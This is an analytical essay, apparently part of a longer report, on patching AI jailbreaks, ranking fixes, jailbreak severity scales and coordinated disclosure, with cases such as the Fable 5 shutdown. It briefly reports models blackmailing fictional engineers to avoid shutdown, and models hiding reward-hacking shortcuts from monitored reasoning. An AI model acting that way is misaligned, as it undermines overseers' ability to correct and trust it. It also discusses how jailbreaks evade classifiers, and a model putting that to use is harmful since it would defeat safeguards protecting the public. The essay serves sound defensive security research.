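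A model also has much less time to improve than an operating system. At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged from the first version, so a fix to that code could remain useful for years. AI developers often replace a model within months. If flaws in a model had a half-life of 2.5 years, testers would find only 13% of them in the first six months.

Automated search can shorten that half-life considerably. But fixing flaws one at a time will do little for a successor model that comes from a new pretraining run. The developer gains more from fixes it can reuse, such as a better classifier or a larger set of training examples, and from fixes that stop many attacks at once.

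### How far one fix reaches

One fix in Firefox stopped a whole class of attacks. Security researchers had found several ways out of the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the program, and all of them relied on the same kind of weakness. Mozilla changed the design to block that route by default instead of fixing each case separately. It later saw in its logs that AI tools had tried this route many times and failed. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a change that removes 12 of 20 flaws at once cuts the failure rate by 60%.

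In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether developers could do the same for jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used six published strategies to attack three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a classifier that screened requests. The harmful requests used for testing were different from those used for training.

The defenders saw as few as one successful jailbreak per strategy. Another AI model then wrote 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these imitations to build five kinds of patch. The best was to train the classifier further on both the imitations and harmless requests.

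With one example per strategy, this patch cut attack success by 99.6% on average when attackers used the same strategies on new requests, and by 93.6% on variants the defenders hadn't seen. Filters that searched for patterns in the text also worked well against the original strategies, but much worse against the variants. Producing more imitations helped far more than using a more capable model to write them.

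Persistent attackers can still succeed after a 15-fold reduction. A variant that worked half the time before the patch would work about 3% of the time afterwards, so 22 independent tries would give an attacker about an even chance of success. Peng and colleagues also chose the variants themselves, whereas real attackers can study the patched system and look for a way around it. And the method helps only if the developer notices the first successful jailbreak.

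Developers now use broader versions of this approach. In August 2026, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier by rewriting the rules that define what it should block, producing new training data from those rules and retraining the classifier. Such a patch can cover a whole category of requests instead of imitations of one jailbreak.

A fix for one category may do nothing for the others. In FAR.AI's tests, ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3, and none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. Random search found more overall. The strong biology filter on Grok 4.5's service is a likely explanation for the drop in biology, though xAI may have changed much more than one safeguard between the two releases.

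### Training on the test

Fixes can be just as narrow when no attacker caused the misbehaviour. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train such behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

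Training a model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas worked better, although the dilemmas were the users' and not the model's. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that resembled the test. It also reports that training on good answers alone lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning behind those answers lowered it to 3%.

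Anthropic's shorter account, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. A perfect score is stronger evidence of general improvement if the model wasn't trained on cases like those in the test. Suppose a model whose general behaviour had improved would pass with probability 99%. A model without that improvement might still pass with probability 95% if it had trained on similar cases, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1.04. If its training looked nothing like the test, that probability might be 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.

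The same patch can also generalise differently in different models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can go through identical alignment training and still adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. A developer should therefore test a patch again on each new model, even if it generalised well on the last one.

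### Fixes that hide failures

Some fixes make failures harder to see without preventing them. For example, a developer might penalise a model whenever its written reasoning (the text it produces while working towards an answer) mentions taking a shortcut.

The model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. If it still takes 100 shortcuts but writes about 30 of them instead of 90, the number it writes about has fallen by two thirds even though it cheats as much as before.

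A patch against jailbreaks can also look more effective than it is. Suppose monitoring detects 80% of successful attacks, and the developer builds a patch that stops exactly those. Recorded failures drop to zero, but one in five of the original attacks still works undetected. To find out whether the patch worked, the developer needs a measure it didn't use to build the patch, such as people checking a random sample of conversations or an automated check of the model's finished work.

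### Testing a patched model

The simplest test of a patch is to replay the attacks that led to it on both the patched and unpatched models. The comparison is necessary because testers select these prompts for having worked, and some worked only by luck. Suppose 100 prompts each succeeded once, but would succeed only 30% of the time on a second try against the unpatched model. If 10 succeed after the patch, the patch has reduced successes by about two thirds, from about 30 to 10, rather than by 90%.

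The test also needs variants that the patch's developers haven't seen. A random split of known prompts is too easy, because near-copies end up in both halves. It is better to set aside some variants of each technique, as Peng and colleagues did, and some entire failure families. The held-out variants show whether the patch stops the technique or only some versions of it, and the held-out families show whether it also helps against other kinds of failure.

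These results affect the forecast because attackers respond to patches. If a failure family causes 60% of failures and the patch stops 93.6% of its unseen variants, the failure rate falls by 56% as long as attackers stick with that family. If they switch to another technique that works just as well, the failure rate hardly falls.

To measure that response, the developer should hire new attackers, give them access to the patched system, and let them adapt, because people who worked on the original jailbreak may keep trying variations of it. Suppose skilled testers needed about 6 hours per universal jailbreak before the patch, and five new teams then search for 40 hours each without finding one. By the rule of three, similar teams would now need at least 67 hours on average, with 95% confidence, so the patch has made the search at least 11 times longer. This assumes the new teams are as skilled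 as the old ones and work independently.

The fresh attackers must test the version that the public will use. UK AISI's six-hour result for GPT-5.5, for example, came before OpenAI changed the safeguards, so it doesn't show how long the released version would have withstood attack.

Finally, the test must measure how many harmless requests the patch blocks, since a classifier that blocks everything would pass every attack test. In the earlier example, a model answered ten million requests a day, and 200 of those answers were harmful. If a patch stops all 200 but also blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, it blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests a day, or 50 for every harmful answer it prevents.

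Peng and colleagues set their classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate close to its original level, and measured that rate on real users' conversations with ChatGPT. But they had also trained the classifier on harmless conversations from the same collection, so it might block more requests from other users. A developer should measure refusals on recent, ordinary traffic that was not used in training, and check separately the groups most likely to be wrongly refused, such as biologists or security researchers.

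Patches that loosen a safeguard need attack tests too. Fable 5 launched with classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests and rerouted them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update reduced this rerouting by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no success rates for jailbreaks. Because the update allows requests that are closer to dangerous ones, an attacker may need less disguise to get a dangerous request past the classifier, and attack success rates from before August no longer apply.

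## Deciding what to fix first

Developers usually know of more flaws than they can fix at once, and there will always be more to fix. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Severity is only one of several things that determine how much harm a fix prevents, so fixing the most severe flaw first may not prevent the most harm.

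### A rule for ranking fixes

The value of fixing a flaw now, instead of leaving it for a later round of patches, is roughly

P × S × N × B − C

P is the chance that attackers will find and use the flaw before the later patch. S is the flaw's severity, the additional harm it makes possible. N is the number of systems that share the flaw, B is the share of the failure family that the fix blocks, and C is the value of the legitimate use that the fix also blocks.

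Suppose a developer has two flaws to fix, and its next round of patches is a month away. One is a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a single step of an attack on a power grid. Specialists took 4,000 hours to find it and told only the developer. The other is an indirect prompt injection, already public, that makes four of the developer's products leak pieces of users' documents.

| | Power-grid jailbreak | Document leak |
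|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers use it within a month (P) | 1% | 90% |
| Harm per system if they do (S) | $100 million | $2 million |
| Systems that share it (N) | 1 | 4 |
| Share of the failure family that the fix blocks (B) | 90% | 60% |
| Cost of blocking legitimate use (C) | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Value of fixing it now | $700,000 | $3.3 million |

The jailbreak is fifty times as severe, but fixing the leak now is worth almost five times as much.

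The 1% is estimated from search effort. If capable attackers spend 40 hours a month searching and the jailbreak takes 4,000 hours to find on average, the chance that they find it within a month is 1 − e^(−40/4,000), or about 1%. The jailbreak should be fixed first if P is above 3.9%, which would take about 160 hours of searching a month. Uncertainty about P is also a reason to fix the jailbreak first. A developer who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely should use the average, about 5%, which is above the 3.9% threshold.

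The table leaves out how long each fix takes. Suppose two flaws cause expected harm of a and b dollars per day until the developer fixes them, and the fixes take x and y days. If the developer starts with the first flaw, the second waits x days longer, which costs b × x. The opposite order costs a × y. The developer should therefore start with the first flaw if a/x is greater than b/y, and in general should rank flaws by their expected daily harm divided by the days needed to fix them. If the leak takes ten days to fix and the jailbreak takes one, the jailbreak comes first even with P at 1%.

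Multiplying by N is correct for the leak because each product has its own users, so fixing one of the four products prevents a quarter of the harm. Multiplying can be badly wrong for a jailbreak that works on four models. An attacker who wants one dangerous answer needs only one of them, so fixing three may prevent almost none of the harm, and fixing the fourth may then prevent nearly all of it. In that case the developer should treat the four fixes as a single job, which no company can do alone if the models belong to different companies.

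### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The shutdown of Fable 5 shows how differently two parties can estimate these quantities for the same flaw. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. *Suspending Fable 5 access* reports that an administration official told Axios the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

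Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, posting screenshots shortly after Fable 5 launched. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained really dangerous content.

Then officials heard that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write one exploit. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the government acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were now subject to export controls. The order covered everyone outside the United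 States and all foreign nationals inside it, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. CNAS says the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

The administration described the flaw as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out that the government did not publish the order, which makes its reasoning hard to examine. The official who spoke to Axios said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, whereas Anthropic and CNAS describe a jailbreak of Fable 5. If the jailbreak got past Fable 5's classifiers, it is no evidence of a new problem in Mythos 5, which runs without them, so the government must have had another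 reason to restrict Mythos 5, such as its capabilities.

Anthropic called the flaw "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only verbal evidence. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a summary of the company's statement, reports that Anthropic considered the order a misunderstanding. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and ran the tests that showed weaker models could do the same. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin.

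The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

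### What Amazon's report was evidence for

It was clear without Amazon's report that Fable 5 had flaws. The claim that attackers could get hacking help from Fable 5 that was unavailable from any other public model is more specific, and it could have justified withdrawing the model.

If an official gave this claim a 10% probability before the report, the likelihood ratio of 1.1 from the earlier example of a narrow jailbreak would raise it only to 11%.

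Anthropic's test of weaker models then lowers the probability that the claim is true. If the claim is false, other models can certainly reproduce whatever the researchers got out of Fable 5. If it is true, the researchers would probably have shown something that only Fable 5 could do. Assuming a 20% chance that they wouldn't have, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the probability falls to 2.4%.

That 20% may be too low, because researchers who stopped at their first success, or who deliberately chose a harmless demonstration, could easily have reported only routine results from a badly broken model. If the chance was 70% instead, the probability falls only to about 8%. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how long the researchers searched or what else they tried, and it ran the comparison itself.

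UK AISI's earlier jailbreak of Fable 5 was arguably more worrying than what Amazon reported, because the jailbreak also worked in multi-step tasks, whereas Amazon's report contained only one exploit.

### What each side assumed about further failures

Blocking Amazon's technique would have been enough if it had been the only way past the safeguards. Shutting the whole model down makes sense if there are probably other ways past them, some of them are serious, and attackers might use them before the developer can respond.

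Whether the shutdown was worthwhile depends on how likely it was to prevent a disaster and how harmful that disaster would be. Suppose that, if the official's claim was true, attackers had a 5% chance of causing a disaster during the 18 days. With an 11% chance that the claim was true, the shutdown had about a 0.5% chance of preventing a disaster, so it was worthwhile if a disaster would do more than about 180 times as much harm as the shutdown. The test of weaker models lowered the chance that the claim was true to 2.4%, which raised the required ratio to more than 800. An official worried about a successful attack on banks or hospitals could defend the first ratio and perhaps the second, but the case for keeping the model offline was clearly weaker after the test.

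How the episode ended also doesn't fit the assumption that there were many serious bypasses. If they existed on June 12, a classifier aimed at one technique would have left most of them open on July 1. If CAISI found the old safeguards as strong as Anthropic says, the government's estimate changed more than the model did. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

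Anthropic assumed that a minor jailbreak tends to stay minor. This is true if the technique confuses a classifier only about borderline requests. But if the technique makes every request look somewhat safer, borderline requests would get through first, and clearly harmful ones might follow with a little more work. Anyone who can see the classifier's scores can easily distinguish the two cases by applying the technique to clearly harmful requests and measuring how far the scores fall, even if the classifier still blocks every request.

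FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and found none, which supports Anthropic's view. But its researchers probably tested the new classifier, because most of their testing period fell after Fable 5's return. Anthropic itself acted as if more findings might follow Amazon's, announcing a team to watch for new jailbreak reports around the clock.

The patch looks odd under the priority rule. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, S was close to zero and blocking the technique prevented almost no harm, while C was certainly above zero. Anthropic kept C down by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, but it doesn't say how many more requests the new classifier blocks. If the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of a million daily coding requests, 5,000 requests a day would get a weaker model's answer. The patch was still worthwhile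 for Anthropic because it helped get the model back online. It could also have been worthwhile for the public if the technique would have led to something worse.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

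| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
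| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The first and third axes concern different skills. A jailbreak might give expert hackers something new but require a lot of prompting skill, or the reverse. If the model mixes many wrong answers with the right ones, capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell them apart.

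Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are.

Adding scores on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying P by S. If each point on an axis stood for a fivefold increase, three extra points would mean 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 times the risk, whichever axes they came from. The power-grid jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for breadth and discoverability, so a public jailbreak with a moderate capability gain could rank above it, just as in the priority rule. The weakness is that every axis counts equally. If capability gain runs from 1 to 4 and each point means a fivefold increase, the worst jailbreak counts as only 125 times as harmful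 as the mildest one above zero, but a regional blackout is far more than 125 times as harmful as a stolen password.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of logging software. In all three examples, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. Two are set in that month with an imaginary model, when no other tool could find the flaw. The third uses a present-day model, and because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

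By this standard, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right. Measuring severity against what attackers can already do is sound, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble gaining trust. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but contest the severity of their findings and set their own timetable for fixes.

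A moving baseline can also give a score of zero to a harmful flaw that several models share. Suppose two companies' models can both be jailbroken into writing the same dangerous program, and nothing else can write it. Each company can count the other's model as an existing tool and score its own flaw as zero. Both scores would be correct in the sense that fixing either model alone prevents no harm, but fixing both would prevent all of it. Assessors could avoid this by scoring the shared flaw once, against a baseline that leaves out every model that has it.

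Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak produced one extremely dangerous result, has no quick fix, or combines with other known flaws into something much worse. This rule makes sense for an alarm, but it distorts a ranking. If assessors overrate flaws as often as they underrate them but correct only the underrated ones, the overrated flaws take time away from more urgent work.

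### CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum

CNAS also proposes four axes, but designed them for a government deciding how to respond. "Universality" and "unlocks" roughly match Anthropic's breadth and capability gain. "Diffusion" measures how widely the jailbreak is available. At the low end, only one highly skilled team can use it, and at the high end, anyone can copy a published prompt.

The fourth axis, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have moved up this axis within days. Anthropic's scale has no equivalent axis and covers depth only indirectly, since a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

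CNAS links the assessment to a range of responses, from mildest to most severe: patching the jailbreak, making wider corrections to the safeguards, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and ending public access. In June the government went almost straight to the most severe. The government can also protect the likely targets, for instance by helping to secure power companies' computers if a jailbreak makes attacks on them easier. This may be better when a flaw is severe but hard to patch. Such a flaw has a small B in the priority rule, so a patch is worth little even though the danger is great.

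Ferreira reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November 2026 that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, which is unsurprising because Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum. An industry-wide system would reduce the risk that companies and governments have to translate between incompatible scales, but it would not resolve Resilient Cyber's objection about ownership.

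### What software security learned about severity scores

The Forum modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. CVSS gives organisations a common language, but they also came to use it to decide what to fix first, and it works badly for that. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random.

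The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 features of the flaw and data from companies that observe attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that follow EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work of a CVSS-based strategy.

Suppose one flaw has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of being exploited, and another has a score of 6.5 and a 60% chance. To deserve equal priority, the first would have to do 600 times as much harm if exploited. CVSS scores don't show whether it would, because a 9.8 doesn't represent any fixed multiple of the harm of a 6.5. So multiplying a flaw's score by its chance of exploitation doesn't give its expected harm.

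Even a good forecast of exploitation doesn't measure how much harm a particular organisation would suffer. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is a serious threat in a model that can change a company's live systems without approval. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has therefore replaced deadlines based on CVSS severity scores with a decision framework called SSVC, which also considers whether attackers are already using a flaw and how exposed the affected system is. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't do the extra work of adapting a jailbreak score to their own systems, because most never did it for CVSS.

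Nobody has built an equivalent for jailbreaks of EPSS, which estimates how likely a software flaw is to be exploited. Building one would require a long list of known jailbreaks and a record of which ones attackers later used. Software flaws have public identifiers that make such a record possible, but two people may describe the same jailbreak in completely different words. A developer that runs its own model does have an advantage over most software companies, because it can see every request. It can search its logs for a reported technique and count how many accounts tried it in the past month. For an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers, the developer has no such logs and must rely on public signs that a technique is spreading.

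### Which scales count related failures

None of this uses much of what one failure implies about others. The table matches the parts of the priority rule to the scales.

| Part of the rule | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Software practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of use (P) | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Diffusion | EPSS |
| Severity (S) | Capability gain, breadth | Unlocks, universality, depth | CVSS |
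| Systems that share the flaw (N) | Not scored | Tested, but not scored | Left to each organisation |
| Share of the family that a fix blocks (B) | Only a reason to raise the level if there is no quick fix | Not scored | Not scored |

Breadth and universality come closest to measuring the chance that other techniques exploit the same weakness, but they count only the tasks that one known technique unlocks. Anthropic's assessors may raise a jailbreak's severity level when it combines with other open findings, but this too covers only known flaws. CNAS's procedure does better than its axes, because CNAS wants the government to reproduce each reported jailbreak and variants of it, and to try it on other companies' models, before judging its severity.

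The bug bounty programme 0DIN uses its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* to rate a technique by how well it works across models, topics and scenarios. Thal (2026) describes the current version, which measures how much prohibited content a model produces in areas such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 10. The score reflects transfer that testers have already observed, but not variants of a technique that nobody has tried.

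Those variants can change what a developer should fix first. Suppose the power-grid jailbreak is one of ten flaws with the same cause, and attackers have a 1% chance of finding each within the month. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A fix that blocks 90% of the family is then worth about $8.4 million instead of $700,000, while fixing the document leak is worth $3.3 million. Four such flaws would be just enough to put the jailbreak first. But if the patch stops only the reported flaw, it is worth only about $700,000, and the leak should come first.

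The developer can find out which case it is in before committing to a patch. If testers spend a day varying the reported technique and find three more that work, the family is probably large, and a fix that covers the shared cause is worth the extra time. If a week of variations produces nothing, the developer can block the one technique and move on to the leak.

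## Whom to tell, and when

The specialists who found the power-grid jailbreak told only its developer. Whether that was right depends mainly on how likely someone else is to find the flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery, and how likely the flaw is to work on other developers' models. The usual compromise between silence and publication is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells affected developers first and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. A high chance of rediscovery is a reason to keep the delay short, and a high chance that the flaw works on other models is a reason to tell every affected developer at once.

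### Thirty days or ninety

Suppose someone who finds a flaw can agree to wait 30 or 90 days before publishing it. The developer paces its work to the deadline and has an 80% chance of a working fix after 30 days and a 95% chance after 90. If the finder publishes before there is a fix, people who copy the attack do $10 million of harm. An attacker who finds the flaw independently during the delay does $10 million of harm a month until the delay ends.

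If attackers find the flaw at a constant low rate of ρ per month, the expected harm during a delay of D months is about

$10 million × ρ × D²/2

The delay is squared because a longer delay gives attackers more time both to find the flaw and to use it, so tripling the delay raises this harm about ninefold. The table adds the harm from missing the deadline, for two rates that roughly span the evidence from software.

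| Rate of rediscovery by attackers | Expected harm with a 30-day delay | Expected harm with a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a month | $2.0 million | $0.7 million |
| 7% a month | $2.3 million | $3.4 million |

The shorter delay is better if the rate is above about 4% a month. That threshold falls to about 0.8% a month if the finder publishes only a general description, because missing the deadline then costs $2 million instead of $10 million.

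### One developer or four

Now suppose three rival models each have a 60% chance of sharing the flaw, so 1.8 of them do on average. If the finder tells only the first developer, there is a 20% chance that the developer's fix or announcement alerts attackers, who then do $5 million of harm through each vulnerable rival. The expected harm is 20% × 1.8 × $5 million, or $1.8 million.

If the finder tells all four developers, they can fix their models before any public announcement. But telling three more developers adds, say, a 6% chance of a leak, which would expose the first model too. The expected harm from a leak is 6% × 2.8 × $5 million, or about $0.8 million. Telling only the first developer is better if the chance that the failure transfers to each rival's model is below about 14%.

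The two considerations can conflict, because the slowest of the four developers may need 90 days when the risk of rediscovery justifies waiting only 30. The developers can reduce this problem by deploying each fix as soon as it is ready and delaying only the announcement. Attackers can't compare the old and new versions of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, so an unannounced fix reveals less than a software patch does. But someone who already uses the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working and may try it on other models.

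The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Reporting a jailbreak to the developer therefore helps only with later releases, and publishing the jailbreak permanently exposes the existing copies.

### How often two people find the same software flaw

Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. For software there are two well-known estimates, both from 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 programs that exploit flaws with no public fix. Other people found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

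*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counts how often at least two separate parties reported the same serious flaw to the software's maker.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

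Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarises the first version of this study, which gave a range of 15% to 20%. Herr and colleagues lowered the range after finding that some apparent duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different searchers. Ablon and Bogart's collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold. They suggest that people who find flaws for such a collection look for different kinds, and use different methods, from people who report flaws to software makers. Herr and colleagues studied products that many bounty hunters were searching at once. Ablon and Bogart's collection is also small, with adequate dates for only 127 exploits. About 60% of its flaws were in closed-source software, whereas Herr and colleagues used open-source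 projects.

In RAND's own data, about a quarter of the exploits did not survive 1.5 years after discovery. That is equivalent to losing 17% a year, which is much closer to the higher estimates. The 5.76% figure is a median across years for a whole stockpile, which probably included many old flaws that had already proved hard to find.

Both studies miss some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could count only those that became public, so they would have missed a second government that found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues' count effectively ends when a patch comes out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. Even before then, records can be incomplete. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for three years, but OpenSSL's records list only one.

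For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues observed in a year came within a month of the first report. Patches prevent later reports, so this figure exaggerates how quickly the risk falls. But if rediscovery is concentrated in the first weeks, a developer gains more from a quick partial fix than from a complete one two months later.

These rates are probably too low for software today. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. AI searches also find the same flaws repeatedly. In November Anthropic lowered its count of the flaws Claude had found in open-source software, partly because many were duplicates of its other findings. Repeat finds by one company don't count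 as rediscovery, but an outsider running the same model may well find the same flaws.

### Jailbreaks that people found twice

In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper was generating test data for a system that monitors AI agents and noticed that one of the prompts could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Making it work reliably on one model took two or three hours. Within days it had worked on three of four leading models without model-specific changes. Pliny the Liberator independently developed a similar method, which worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Other researchers had already published every component of Barton-Cooper's jailbreak.

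This shows that rediscovery happens, but not how often, because people notice when two jailbreaks resemble each other and rarely remark on one that nobody else has found. The rediscovery rates measured for software also include people who report flaws responsibly, but calculating the delay requires the rate for attackers alone.

The case does suggest that the two probabilities go together. If a jailbreak was built in an afternoon from published parts and works on several models without adjustment, someone else will probably think of it, and it will probably work on other models too. Its finder should tell many developers and agree to only a short delay. A bypass that exploits a quirk of one company's classifier and took specialists months to find justifies a longer delay and telling fewer developers.

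Anthropic's draft severity scale blurs this distinction, because a jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential can get the lowest discoverability score even if others could easily find it.

### What bounty hunters may say

Barton-Cooper reported the jailbreak to xAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Gleave, who wrote about the episode with Barton-Cooper in August 2026, says Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with biological and similar weapons, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

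The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* let participants reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or details of the test questions and classifiers. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A working prompt is dangerous until the developer fixes the flaw, and the answers it produced may remain dangerous long afterwards. Details of a classifier would help people get around it. Developers also have self-interested reasons. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that a successful jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises strong safeguards, and that written records of a risk could help someone sue the company for negligence. They offer no direct evidence that any developer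 ignored a report for these reasons.

The good reasons for secrecy do not require permanent silence about the existence of a jailbreak that the developer has fixed, and they do not justify keeping it from other developers who may have the same flaw. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say it is unclear whether the current agreements allow a finder to tell a second company. In the example with four developers, allowing the finder to tell only the first would more than double the expected harm.

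By contrast, when Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it normally aims to publish details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch comes out, if that is sooner. Jailbreaks may deserve more caution because patches often stop only some variants, but that justifies withholding only the prompt.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that looser terms are possible. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Cyber risks are not obviously less severe than biological ones, so Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the programme's openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government shut Fable 5 down.

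They also say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. That is slightly overstated, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* describes a form that accepts reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats.

### Reaching every affected developer

By default, organisations that receive a report don't pass it on. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone whose jailbreak works on many models has to fill in a different form for each developer. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that doing this for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

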